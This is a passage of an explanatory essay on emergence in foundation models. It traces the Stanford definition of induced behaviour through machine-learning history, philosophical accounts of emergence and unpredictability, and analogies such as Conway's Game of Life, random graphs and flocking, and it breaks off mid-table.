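# Emergence in foundation models: induced behaviour and its unanticipated consequences

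## What it means for behaviour to be induced rather than constructed

In research on foundation models, a system shows emergence when its behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, a group of more than a hundred people at Stanford University, gave the word this meaning in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They also called emergence "the source of scientific excitement and anxiety about unanticipated consequences". The same group coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

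A thermostat's behaviour is constructed, because it turns on the heating below 19 degrees by following a rule that somebody wrote into it. Behaviour is induced when people set up a process that keeps adjusting a system until it does well on examples, and then accept whatever behaviour results. Because nobody writes induced behaviour down, it may be something nobody had in mind, and it may turn out better or worse than anyone expected.

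That a behaviour is induced and that it is surprising are separate claims. A trained spam filter's ability to catch spam is induced but expected. Programs that people write line by line often surprise their authors with bugs. The definition therefore suggests a link between induction and surprise without establishing one.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 has 175 billion of them (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). Before training, the parameters are random. A number called the seed determines the random choices, so two training runs that differ only in their seed start with different parameters and may produce different models.

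Training also needs a number to reduce. This is the loss, which is large when the model does badly. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be only part of a word). It assigns a probability to every candidate, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the word that actually came next. A probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3, a probability of 50% about 0.7, and full certainty in the right word gives zero. The probability of a whole text x, made up of the words s₁ to sₙ, is the product of these next-word probabilities:

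p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues set up GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, in this way. Lowering the average loss makes the training text as a whole more probable under the model.

Gradient descent does the lowering. For each parameter θ, the training program works out how fast the loss L would rise if that parameter rose slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step the other way:

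new θ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here η sets the step size. The program repeats this step for each batch of text. No one enters facts or rules of grammar at any point in the procedure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University points out in an explainer that no programmer tells a language model that apples grow on trees or that the verb "bring" needs an object, yet trained models learn both.

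In pretraining, developers first run the procedure on a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning is later training on narrower data, such as thousands of labelled examples of one task, and it changes the parameters again. A prompt is text that a user gives the model at the time of use, and it leaves the parameters unchanged. It can contain an instruction, some worked examples (Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100) or both.

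The balance between the training stages has shifted since 2021. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, including refinement for specific tasks. Refinement gives developers more control over a model's behaviour, but it still works by adjusting parameters in response to examples or scores, so the behaviour it produces is also induced.

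### From rules to prompts

Bommasani and colleagues described the history of AI since the 1990s as one in which people wrote less and less of a system's behaviour themselves. Spam filters are a convenient example because people have built them in nearly every way this history covers.

People write the rules of SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, by hand. The program runs a series of tests on each message and adds up the scores of those that match to get the message's spam score, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. SpamAssassin Rules* explains. One sample rule in the program's own documentation, Apache SpamAssassin's *Mail::SpamAssassin::Conf*, checks for a sender's address that mixes digits with letters. When such a filter discards a legitimate message, somebody can find the rule responsible and probably the person who wrote it. Even this filter is not entirely handwritten, since the 3.x versions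 used a neural network to set the number of points for each test, according to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?*.

In machine learning, the first of the report's three steps, a person supplies examples and a learning algorithm works out how to solve the task. Paul Graham's *A Plan for Spam* (2002) describes a program that counted words in good and bad mail, turned the counts into a spam probability for each word, and rejected any message whose combined probability was above 0.9. Some of the best signs it found were ones that hardly anyone would have written down, such as "modalities", a word common in Nigerian fraud letters, and "FF0000", the web code for bright red.

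Training determined the weights here, but a person still chose which features of a message received them. In the first version, the word "free" had a spam probability of 0.76 wherever it appeared. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham had the program treat words in the subject line as separate items, which gave "free" a probability of 0.98 in the subject line and 0.65 in the body. If a message contains "free" in both places, and one treats the two as independent evidence and starts from even odds, its probability of being spam is 0.98 × 0.65 / (0.98 × 0.65 + 0.02 × 0.35), or about 0.99. The program calculated the probabilities for "free" from word counts, but Graham decided that it should count the subject line separately. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of work feature engineering.

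Deep learning, the second step, removed much of the need for hand-designed features from about 2010. A deep network passes its input through many layers, each of which computes new quantities from the layer before, and training sets the parameters of all the layers together. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of image recognition, where networks that took in raw pixels replaced methods that used expert-designed features. A deep spam filter would take in the message as raw text. If treating the subject line differently helped, training could produce that distinction inside the network, along with others that nobody has a name for. The developer would still need many labelled messages and would still have set out to build a spam filter.

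With foundation models, the developer no longer makes even that last decision. The developer pretrains the model on a task that needs no labels, because the answers are already in the text. BERT, one of the report's main examples, learned by filling in missing words, as in "I like ___ sprouts". A user can paste a message into a general model like GPT-3 and ask whether it is spam, even though no one collected spam to train the model for this task and its parameters don't change. This is in-context learning, the report's chief example of emergence in a foundation model. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and Bommasani and colleagues described its in-context learning as a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise".

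Induced behaviour can be anticipated. GPT-3's builders were looking for in-context learning, the best-known case of behaviour that nobody constructed, even if its success surprised many others. When Radford and colleagues presented GPT-2, they had already speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform tasks that people demonstrate in text, because doing so helps to predict the text. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would improve strongly with size, and they trained GPT-3 to test that hypothesis.

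### What people still decide

Developers shape induced behaviour without specifying it in detail. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that developers set the network's basic architecture (usually a variant of the Transformer), the broad type of data, and the high-level training algorithm, which includes the objective (what training rewards). He compares this to choosing the species of a plant and giving it water, sunlight and a trellis. The gardener can predict roughly where the plant will grow, but has very little idea where each leaf will be.

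For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues collected web pages linked from the forum Reddit, kept those whose links had earned at least three points from users, and removed Wikipedia, which left slightly over 8 million documents. They wanted varied text and avoided choosing it for particular tasks. But some of the documents contained French phrases beside their English translations, where writers were explaining a quotation or a point of grammar. GPT-2 therefore had material from which to learn translation, although nobody had programmed it to translate.

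In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) object to the common practice of calling a property emergent when a model has it "despite not being explicitly trained for it". They see two ways to read that phrase. The first is that the model never saw any training data for the property. They know of no evidence that this has ever happened, since nobody has a method for relating a given output to all the relevant evidence in the data. The second is that the training data did cover the property and the developers were unaware of it. In that case, they write, training is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web".

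This is a good objection to the view that emergent abilities come from nothing. It is much weaker against the 2021 definition, which requires only that no one constructed the behaviour, because plain learning from data meets that requirement. The objection does change the explanation for why developers are surprised. On the second reading, they fail to foresee a behaviour because they do not know what is in their own data, since 8 million documents are too many for anyone to read.

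### Three senses of emergence

Jacob Steinhardt criticised the report's definition almost at once. In his response, *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he agreed that emergence was one of the two most important themes but thought the definition "better matches" a self-organising system, in which order forms through local interactions among the parts, with no outside plan for the result. *Neuron-based Multifractal Analysis of Neuron Interaction Dynamics in Large Models* (2024) applies this idea to training. The interactions of artificial neurons start out random and develop into orderly patterns, and new abilities follow. On this view, self-organisation is a process that tends to produce emergence.

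Steinhardt preferred to keep "emergence" for qualitative changes in behaviour that come from varying a quantity. His simplest example is ice melting as the temperature rises. He is probably right about how the word was used before. But the report's usage is more useful for thinking about consequences nobody foresaw, because it draws attention to whether anyone specified the behaviour, which Steinhardt's definition leaves open.

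Steinhardt's version caught on. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to language models, calling an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti and colleagues (2025), found that academic papers use this definition most. A plainer name for an emergent ability in this sense is a scale-dependent ability. The usual example is three-digit addition, on which models of 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. CSET points out that Wei and colleagues' one-line definition includes neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both matter to their argument.

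Complexity scientists tend to use "emergence" in yet another sense. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines it as, at minimum, a reorganisation of a system that makes possible a new and often smaller description that still predicts what the system will do. For example, a few bulk quantities are enough to predict a fluid's flow without tracking the position and momentum of every molecule. Emergence in this sense need not be sudden, but establishing it requires evidence about the inside of the system, so even a very steep rise in a test score cannot establish it. Krakauer and colleagues think that ordinary words such as "learning" and "compression" cover most of what language-model researchers call emergent.

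Something can be emergent in one sense without being emergent in the others. Graham's word counter has induced behaviour, but there is no reason to apply either of the other two labels to it. Ice changes in kind as it warms, and its molecules reorganise, but its behaviour isn't induced, because nobody trained it. Engineers can describe a pocket calculator without mentioning electrons, yet people seldom call it emergent, because its designers intended exactly what it does. GPT-3's addition is both induced and scale-dependent, but only a study of the network could show whether a reorganisation lies behind it.

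Each sense of emergence also relates to surprise differently. Induced behaviour can surprise people because nobody specified it. A scale-dependent ability can surprise them because, according to Wei and colleagues, extrapolating from smaller models would not reveal it. Krakauer and colleagues, by contrast, value reorganisation because it means systems take less effort to predict and control. An engineer, for example, can build a bridge without using quantum mechanics.

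Writers often shift between these meanings. Bommasani and colleagues do so within a few pages of their 2021 report, first defining emergence as induction and then writing of "surprising emergence which results from scale", which is close to the second sense. An argument that starts from the fact that all neural networks learn their behaviour and concludes that larger ones will acquire new powers without warning has changed the meaning of "emergence".

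### Homogenization, and why the report feared the combination

Bommasani and colleagues summed up the significance of foundation models in two words, emergence and homogenization. Homogenization is the reliance of many applications on the same few methods or models, and it grew along with emergence. Machine learning let many applications share a learning algorithm, deep learning let them share a network architecture, and foundation models let them share the model itself. By 2021 almost all leading language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5.

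An improvement to a shared model reaches everything that people build on it, and fields with little data of their own, such as parts of medicine and law, can use what the model learned elsewhere. Flaws in the model spread the same way. Bommasani and colleagues compare such a flaw to a manufacturing fault in a part that goes into many makes of car or aeroplane.

The harm depends partly on who bears the errors. Suppose ten companies screen their incoming mail with ten unrelated filters, each of which wrongly blocks one honest sender in a hundred. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten block the same person is effectively zero (0.01 to the tenth power). If all ten companies instead use the same model with the same settings, the total number of wrongful blocks stays the same on average, but one honest sender in a hundred cannot reach any of them. For decisions about loans or jobs,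 the report warns of consistent and arbitrary rejection of the same individuals.

Flaws can spread through shared parts without emergence, as they do when a faulty part is built into many cars. Emergence adds uncertainty about the part itself. An engineer can test a bolt against a specification, but the developer of a foundation model has no complete specification of what the model should do, because its behaviour came from training and its uses are still open. Bommasani and colleagues argue that emergence leaves people unsure what a model can do and where it fails, and that homogenization then carries the unknown flaws into every system built on the model. They therefore called aggressive homogenization through such models "risky business". Steinhardt added that reliance on shared models would slow any response to new problems.

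The argument depends on flaws surviving adaptation, and they do not always survive. The report says that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if the people who build on it take suitable precautions, such as filtering its output. It also says that homogenization is not inevitable. But such precautions work against flaws that somebody has noticed, and in 2021 the people who adapted a model had no automatic way to report what they found to its developer, so ten firms could find the same defect and each think it was specific to their own system.

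## Philosophical arguments from emergence to unpredictability

By the 2021 definition, nobody constructed a foundation model's behaviour, but somebody might still have foreseen it. The worry about unanticipated consequences depends on how often people can foresee such behaviour. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about a similar question, whether someone who knew everything about the parts of a thing could work out what the whole would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence, in its general sense, as dependence on the parts combined with autonomy from them. Many philosophers have explained this autonomy as a failure of prediction, but they have meant very different things by such a failure.

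### Effects that do not add up

John Stuart Mill contrasted mechanics with chemistry in *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic*. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. The joint effect is the sum of the separate effects, so anyone who knows what each force does alone can calculate what a new combination will do. Chemical effects do not generally add up this way. Water has none of the distinctive properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and the taste of sugar of lead is not the sum of the tastes of its ingredients. Mill thought that chemists, with the knowledge they then had, could find out what a new combination would produce only by trying it. He called the laws that apply in such cases "heteropathic".

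Mill expected these effects to become predictable. Chemists could already list many properties that the compound of any acid with any base would have. He hoped that by studying enough compounds they would find a fixed relation between the properties of elements and those of their compounds, and could then predict a compound's properties before making it. He also noticed that some properties of an object can be the sum of its parts' properties while others are not. A compound weighs exactly as much as its elements, for example, but its taste need not be the sum of their tastes. So when addition fails for a property, people lose one way of predicting it but may have others.

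The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad (1925) went further in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, calling a property of a whole emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts. That knowledge includes how the parts behave alone and in other combinations, and how they fit together in this one. A clock's behaviour is not emergent in this sense, since a person who has never seen a clock could predict it from the arrangement of the springs and wheels and the general laws of mechanics. Broad's example of a substance with seemingly emergent properties was silver chloride. As far as anyone then knew, a chemist could not work out what it is like by studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds. If chemistry really was emergent, even a "mathematical archangel" who could see atoms and calculate without limit would need a sample of the compound to learn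 its properties.

Broad acknowledged that he might be wrong about chemistry, and within a few years he lost his best example when physicists began using quantum mechanics to explain chemical bonds. It is hard to tell whether something cannot be deduced or has just not been deduced yet. Broad's kind of emergence also makes only the first encounter unpredictable. Even if he had been right about silver chloride, a chemist who had examined one sample would have known by ordinary induction what to expect from the next.

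### Strong emergence and mere surprise

Broad's idea is now usually called strong emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defined a phenomenon as strongly emergent when truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, find the idea hard to make sense of, because a correct theory of the parts already makes predictions about any collection of them.

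Whoever is right about consciousness, strong emergence does not support an argument about what a language model will do, because the model's output is the result of arithmetic. Anyone with the parameters, the prompt and the random choices can calculate it, given enough time.

Chalmers also defined weak emergence as phenomena that are unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level. Because this definition includes surprise, we must already know that people did not expect a model's behaviour before we can call it weakly emergent. The label therefore cannot be a reason to think that people will fail to expect the behaviour.

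Whether a behaviour is unexpected also depends on whose expectations are used. In a 1990 note that he attached to the essay, Chalmers called emergence "a psychological property" because it depends on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) similarly argues that nothing is expected or unexpected without someone to judge it. For example, GPT-3's in-context learning surprised many people but not the model's builders.

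The 1990 note also defines emergence much as the Stanford group did three decades later: people design a system according to certain principles, and interesting properties arise that were not among their goals. His examples included neural networks, which he said people design only at a low level while hoping that complex abilities will appear. This counts against any simple link between emergence and surprise, because people who hope for an ability have at least imagined it.

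### Weak emergence in the Game of Life

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a large-scale state of a system as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rule that governs the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule repeatedly until the state appears or fails to appear. The definition depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, regardless of what anyone expects or has found. Even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to go through the steps.

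Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells change together at each step:

- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies.

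The glider is a pattern of five living cells. Here is one full cycle, with living cells shown as #:

```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top cell and the bottom-left cell have one living neighbour each, so they die. The dead cell just above the bottom-left one has three living neighbours and comes alive, as does the dead cell below the middle of the bottom row. The dead cell in the centre has five living neighbours and stays dead. In the next step, one cell dies with a single neighbour and another with four, while two more come alive. Two cells die and two come alive in each of the third and fourth steps. At step 4 the original shape is back, one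 cell lower and one cell further right.

The glider's cells do not move, and the rule mentions neither motion nor shapes. Conway did not design the glider, which his colleague Richard Guy came across while the group was following the growth of another pattern. But once somebody has worked through the four steps in which the pattern shifts one cell diagonally, they can predict its path on an otherwise empty grid without simulating it. After 4,000 steps, it will be 1,000 cells further along its diagonal. Chalmers used gliders to illustrate weak emergence in his sense. A lone glider's path hardly qualifies as weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, and Bedau himself lists the glider among the simple patterns whose future people can easily work out.

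The R pentomino, the pattern that Guy was following, is a better example of Bedau's idea. It also starts with five living cells, but it grows irregularly, throwing off gliders and debris. After 100 steps it consists of five square blocks, an oscillating bar, a glider and some unstable clusters. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it grows for ever except to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, within a region of 51 by 109 cells. Bedau also knew of no proof that a shortcut is impossible, but he regarded the claim that there is none as an empirical one with good support.

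No procedure can decide, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will ever settle. The proof relies on Conway's demonstration that gliders and other patterns can act as the logic gates of a computer able to run any program, since no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. This result concerns the unlimited future. Anyone who wants to know the state of a finite pattern at step 5,000 can simulate 5,000 steps.

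### Forecasting without a derivation

A person who cannot derive what a particular grid will do may still know what grids usually do. Bedau asks whether a random starting grid will produce, within its first 100 steps, a glider that survives for at least twelve. For most individual grids, the only way to find out is to run them. But running many random grids shows that most of them produce such a glider, and the measured frequency is a law that also covers random grids nobody has run.

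Knowing the rule may help less than having watched some runs. Suppose a fraction p of cells is alive, and suppose, as a shortcut, that each cell's state is independent of its neighbours'. Adding up the chances that a dead cell has three living neighbours and that a living cell has two or three gives the fraction alive at the next step:

new p = 28p³(1 − p)⁵(3 − p)

By this formula, a grid that starts half full should settle with 37% of its cells alive, but simulated grids end up at around 3%. The formula is wrong because living cells cluster, so their states are far from independent.

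In *Strong Emergence Arising from Weak Emergence*, Schmickl (2022) found the same kind of contrast in the Game of Life. A model built up from the behaviour of single cells predicted the large-scale outcome badly, while simple large-scale models predicted it well once he had fitted them to simulation data. Fitting those models required running the simulations first, much as Broad's chemist must examine a sample of silver chloride to learn its properties.

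Later philosophers have examined this gap between derivation and prediction. *Setting the Demons Loose* argues that a system can be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can reach its later states faster than the system itself does, without being unpredictable or emergent. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that weak emergence requires both irreducibility and compressible large-scale states, meaning that some description of those states is much shorter than a list of all the details. If she is right, weakly emergent behaviour always contains a pattern that people can learn to recognise and use.

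### Emergence as a reason to expect predictability

Carroll and Parola tried to classify emergence without using anybody's surprise as a criterion. They start from coarse-graining, the replacement of many small-scale details by a few large-scale variables. A large-scale theory emerges from a small-scale one if it makes no difference whether one first lets time pass and then coarse-grains, or first coarse-grains and then lets time pass:

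coarse-grain(evolve small-scale state) = evolve(coarse-grained state)

Two particles of equal mass start on a line at positions 0 and 10 and move at 1 and 3 units per second. After two seconds they are at 2 and 16, so their midpoint is at 9. One can get the same answer by following only the midpoint, which starts at 5 and moves at the average speed of 2. This saves little effort with two particles, but it lets astronomers predict the Earth's orbit without knowing what any of the planet's atoms are doing.

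Carroll and Parola call emergence featureless if it meets this condition and the small-scale theory does not divide the system into parts. In local emergence, each large-scale thing consists of a particular group of small ones, as a small volume of fluid consists of molecules. In nonlocal emergence, a large-scale thing need not consist of a particular group of small ones. A treaty between countries, for instance, is not a particular collection of atoms. In all three types, the small scale fully determines the large. Augmented emergence, their version of strong emergence, adds large-scale variables that nothing at the small scale determines.

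They bring surprise back only within local emergence, and in an objective form. They call emergence direct when a short formula connects the two levels, as when one calculates the density of a fluid from the number and mass of its molecules. They call the glider's emergence incompressible because no formula for it is much shorter than a list of the cell patterns that count as a glider. They suggest that people tend to find direct emergence unsurprising and incompressible emergence surprising. That sounds right as a remark about first impressions, though they offer no measurements, but it implies little about forecasts, since a glider is very easy to predict once found even though it is hard to define in terms of cells.

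On their account, emergence mostly helps forecasters, because they can discard most of the information about a system and still predict what it will do. Krakauer and colleagues value reorganisation for the same reason. In *Emergence*, a long review, the physicist McKenzie (2025) defines an emergent property as one that the individual parts lack, and notes that nobody has established that unpredictability is necessary or sufficient for emergence. *Types and Forms of Emergence* has a category for predictable emergence, and others for emergence that is predictable only in principle or not at all.

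### The argument in premises

With these distinctions, one can write out the argument from induced behaviour to unanticipated consequences in full:

1. Training induces a foundation model's behaviour, and no designer writes it down.
2. If no designer has written a behaviour down, nobody can derive it without running the process that produces it.
3. If nobody can derive a behaviour without running the process that produces it, nobody can foresee it.
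4. If developers cannot foresee a model's behaviour, releasing the model will have consequences that they did not anticipate.

Therefore, releasing a foundation model will have unanticipated consequences.

Premise 1 is roughly what the 2021 definition means. Premise 2 is false as a general principle, provided that "induced" covers behaviour that comes from interaction among parts as well as from training. For example, nobody designs the pressure of a gas, which comes from molecules hitting the walls, as McKenzie notes, but physicists can derive it without tracking individual molecules. In a box of length L, a molecule of mass m moving at speed v towards a wall hits that wall once every 2L/v seconds and transfers momentum 2mv each time, so it exerts an average force of mv²/L. Adding up the forces from N molecules and dividing by the wall's area gives pV = Nm⟨v²⟩, where p is the pressure, V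 is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v². At a fixed temperature the right-hand side is constant, so halving the volume doubles the pressure. The details of the parts matter so little that, according to McKenzie, treating the molecules as classical or as quantum particles gives the same law.

Premise 2 is more plausible for neural networks, because no one has a general method for working out exactly what a long run of gradient descent will produce without carrying it out. But some large-scale quantities, such as the loss, may be much easier to forecast than particular abilities.

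The wider inference, from "nobody constructed it" to "nobody foresaw it", fails in both directions, as real cases show:

| | Foreseen | Unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| **Constructed** | Broad's clock, which keeps time as the arrangement of its parts implies | Software bugs, such as the one that destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996; Chalmers's example of an operating system that overloads at around 35 users, a number that appears nowhere in its design |
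| **Induced** | The doubling of a gas's pressure when its volume halves; a trained spam filter's ability to catch spam | The glider; the discovery by Graham's spam filter that the code for bright red is a strong sign of spam |

Programmers wrote every line of the Ariane 5 software. The engineers had reused guidance code from Ariane 4, for which they had reasoned that a number related to horizontal velocity could never grow too large for the space reserved for it. Ariane 5 flew a different path, the number grew too large, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off.

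The table does not show how often each combination occurs. The Stanford group's anxiety would be reasonable as long as people failed to foresee induced behaviour more often than constructed behaviour, or the failures did more damage. Thought experiments and single cases cannot settle that comparison, because it is about frequencies.

### Other sources of unanticipated consequences

Premise 4 moves from behaviour to consequences, where the relevant work is sociological. In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the American sociologist Robert Merton examined why actions have effects that the people who took them did not foresee. He warned against assuming that such effects are bad, since they may also be welcome. Unwanted effects can also be anticipated, as when a company foresees a harm and decides to accept it.

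Merton's first cause of unanticipated consequences is limited knowledge. Sometimes the outcome depends on too many circumstances for anyone to predict it, and sometimes people could find out more but have good reason to spend their time and money on something else. The second cause is error. People misjudge the situation, draw the wrong inference or carry out the plan badly. Merton thought it especially common to assume that what worked before will work again, as the Ariane engineers did.

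A third cause is what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", where people want the immediate result so much that they do not consider what else may follow. Basic values can have the same effect when people feel bound to act in a certain way and do not consider the results. Finally, a public prediction can change the behaviour it predicts. Merton's example was Marx's forecast that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. The forecast encouraged workers to organise, which helped to slow the trend.

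Only the limit on knowledge is directly connected with emergence. Induced behaviour may also make errors more likely, if developers assume that a new model will behave like the last one. But a company that skips a test to meet a launch date can be surprised just as easily by handwritten software. An unanticipated consequence of a foundation model therefore supports the argument only if the developer could not reasonably have known about it in advance. If a routine test would have revealed the problem, haste or error explains the surprise better than emergence does. Premise 4 also requires the unforeseen behaviour to reach users and matter to them, which depends on the safeguards around the model.

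### The premise that needs evidence

The argument depends most on premise 3, the step from "nobody can derive it" to "nobody can foresee it", which has the least support from philosophy. The premise fails for silver chloride once a chemist has a sample, and for random Life grids once somebody has watched enough of them. Developers are often in a similar position. By the time a company releases a model, it has already trained the model and can observe what it does. The company has usually observed smaller and earlier models too.

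Bedau's account suggests why such observation might fall short. When a system is open to outside influences, a simulation needs all of those influences as input, and people have this knowledge only "in principle". A released model is open because its behaviour depends on what users type and which other systems they connect it to. Tests before release cover only a sample of those conditions, and tests on a smaller model examine a different system. How well either kind of test predicts the released model's behaviour is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between kinds of behaviour, just as a compound's weight was easier to predict than its taste.

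## Analogies with other complex systems

Scientists have long studied other systems whose large-scale behaviour nobody specifies, such as crystals, networks, flocks of birds, ant colonies and species. How well they could predict those systems' behaviour is indirect evidence of how well developers can predict a foundation model's. People who make the comparison usually begin with the physicist Philip Anderson's slogan "more is different".

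### Broken symmetry

In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter. But he argued that this does not let anyone work out from those laws how large pieces of matter will behave, because new properties appear as the number of particles grows.

Anderson's first example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogens at the base. The laws of physics that matter here treat the pyramid and its mirror image alike, and the molecule does not stay in either form. The nitrogen atom slips through the triangle of hydrogens and turns the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape but is twice as heavy, and by his figures it inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had seen the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate, although in theory it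 should. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms, and the sugar that living things make always twists the same way and never inverts. In some crystals, reversing the arrangement of charges without outside help would take longer than the age of the universe.

The laws of physics favour neither of a molecule's two mirror-image forms, but a large enough molecule stays stuck in one of them. Physicists call this broken symmetry. Sugar differs from ammonia here only in size and weight, yet a chemist who studies sugar needs the idea of a permanent left-handed or right-handed form, which is no help in studying ammonia.

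Superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold materials, is Anderson's best evidence that such properties are hard to derive. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had every law they needed. They already knew about it because experimenters had come across it in 1911. As with Broad's silver chloride, the first case was the hard one to predict. Once physicists had an explanation, it helped them find new things. Anderson thought that without it Brian Josephson would probably not have discovered the effect named after him, in which currents flow between two superconductors across a thin barrier.

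Anderson also imagined an intelligent being made of gas, who might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than the strangest liquid in a physics laboratory. People find crystals unsurprising because they grew up with them.

The article has become a founding text for research on emergence, although it never uses the word, as the memoir *Philip Warren Anderson* (2025) points out. *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019) argues convincingly that the article fits only weak emergence, not the strong emergence some readers have taken it to support, because Anderson thought that the basic laws do explain the new properties, even if the explanation takes decades to find. He was also cautious about extending his argument, writing that there might be no useful parallel between the way complexity appears in simple physical systems and the way it appears in biology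 and culture, except that in both it is much easier to take a system apart than to predict it from its parts. McKenzie gives a reason for similar caution: brains and economies, unlike solids and liquids, are not simple enough for physicists to analyse definitively.

### Random graphs

Mathematicians have worked out one case of "more is different" completely. It concerns a network that starts as a large number of points, or nodes, and grows as links are added between randomly chosen pairs. In *On the Evolution of Random Graphs*, Erdős and Rényi (1960) asked what such a network typically looks like as the number of links grows. Spencer, in *The Giant Component*, reports a computer run with a million nodes in which the largest connected group contained 168 nodes after 400,000 links and 309,433 after 600,000.

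We can explain the change with a short calculation. Let n be the number of nodes and c the average number of links per node. Each link has two ends, so 600,000 links among a million nodes give c = 1.2. Let S be the fraction of nodes in the largest connected group. The chance that any two nodes are linked is c/(n − 1).

Now pick a node. It lies outside the largest group only if none of its links leads there. For each of the other n − 1 nodes, the chance that our node has a link to it and that it belongs to the largest group is cS/(n − 1). The chance that this happens for none of them is

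(1 − cS/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹

which gets very close to exp(−cS) when n is large. But the chance that a randomly picked node lies outside the largest group is also 1 − S, by the definition of S. Setting the two equal gives

S = 1 − exp(−cS)

S = 0 always satisfies this equation. To see when there is another solution, *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) compares the two sides as S increases from zero. The left side rises with slope 1. The right side starts with slope c and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the right side never gets above the left, and zero is the only solution. If c is greater than 1, the right side starts out ahead and the two must meet again at some positive S:

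| Average links per node (c) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the largest group (S) | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

For c = 1.2 the formula predicts a group of about 314,000 nodes, within 2% of the number in Spencer's run.

This is a phase transition, and whether it surprises anyone depends on what they measure. Someone who recorded the share of nodes in the largest group up to c = 0.9 would see an almost flat line near zero, and would probably expect it to stay there. They could predict the transition much better by recording the average size of the group that a randomly chosen node belongs to. Below the threshold, that average is approximately 1/(1 − c), which is 2 nodes at c = 0.5, 5 at c = 0.8 and 10 at c = 0.9. One divided by the average gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which lie on a straight line that reaches zero at c = 1, where the giant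 group appears.

Some details remain a matter of chance, especially close to the threshold. Spencer describes a run with 100,000 nodes in which the two largest groups had about 2,500 and 1,850 nodes when c was 1.04. By c = 1.06, they had merged with several others into a group of about 9,000, and nobody could have predicted which nodes it would contain.

The giant group grows steeply but without a jump, since S is only about 0.02 at c = 1.01. Spencer and two colleagues also simulated a variant in which the computer draws two candidate links each time and adds the one that joins the smaller groups. This delays the giant group until c is about 1.77. Their simulations strongly suggested that its share then leaps from nothing to around 60%. In 2011 the mathematicians Oliver Riordan and Lutz Warnke proved that this growth is continuous too. So continuous growth can look like a jump in large simulations,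 even to experts who know every rule of the system.

### Flocks and ant trails

In 1987 the computer scientist Craig Reynolds published a program that made simulated birds fly as a flock. Each bird reacts only to the birds near it and follows three rules: steer away from neighbours that are too close, match their average direction and speed, and steer towards their average position. The flock turns together, splits to pass an obstacle and rejoins on the other side, although the program contains no leader and no plan for the flock.

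A simple calculation with the second rule shows how birds can coordinate with others they never see. Suppose four birds fly in a row, each able to see only the birds next to it, and the fourth turns by 40 degrees. At every step, each bird takes the average direction of itself and its visible neighbours:

| | Bird 1 | Bird 2 | Bird 3 | Bird 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0° | 0° | 0° | 40° |
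| **Step 1** | 0° | 0° | 13° | 20° |
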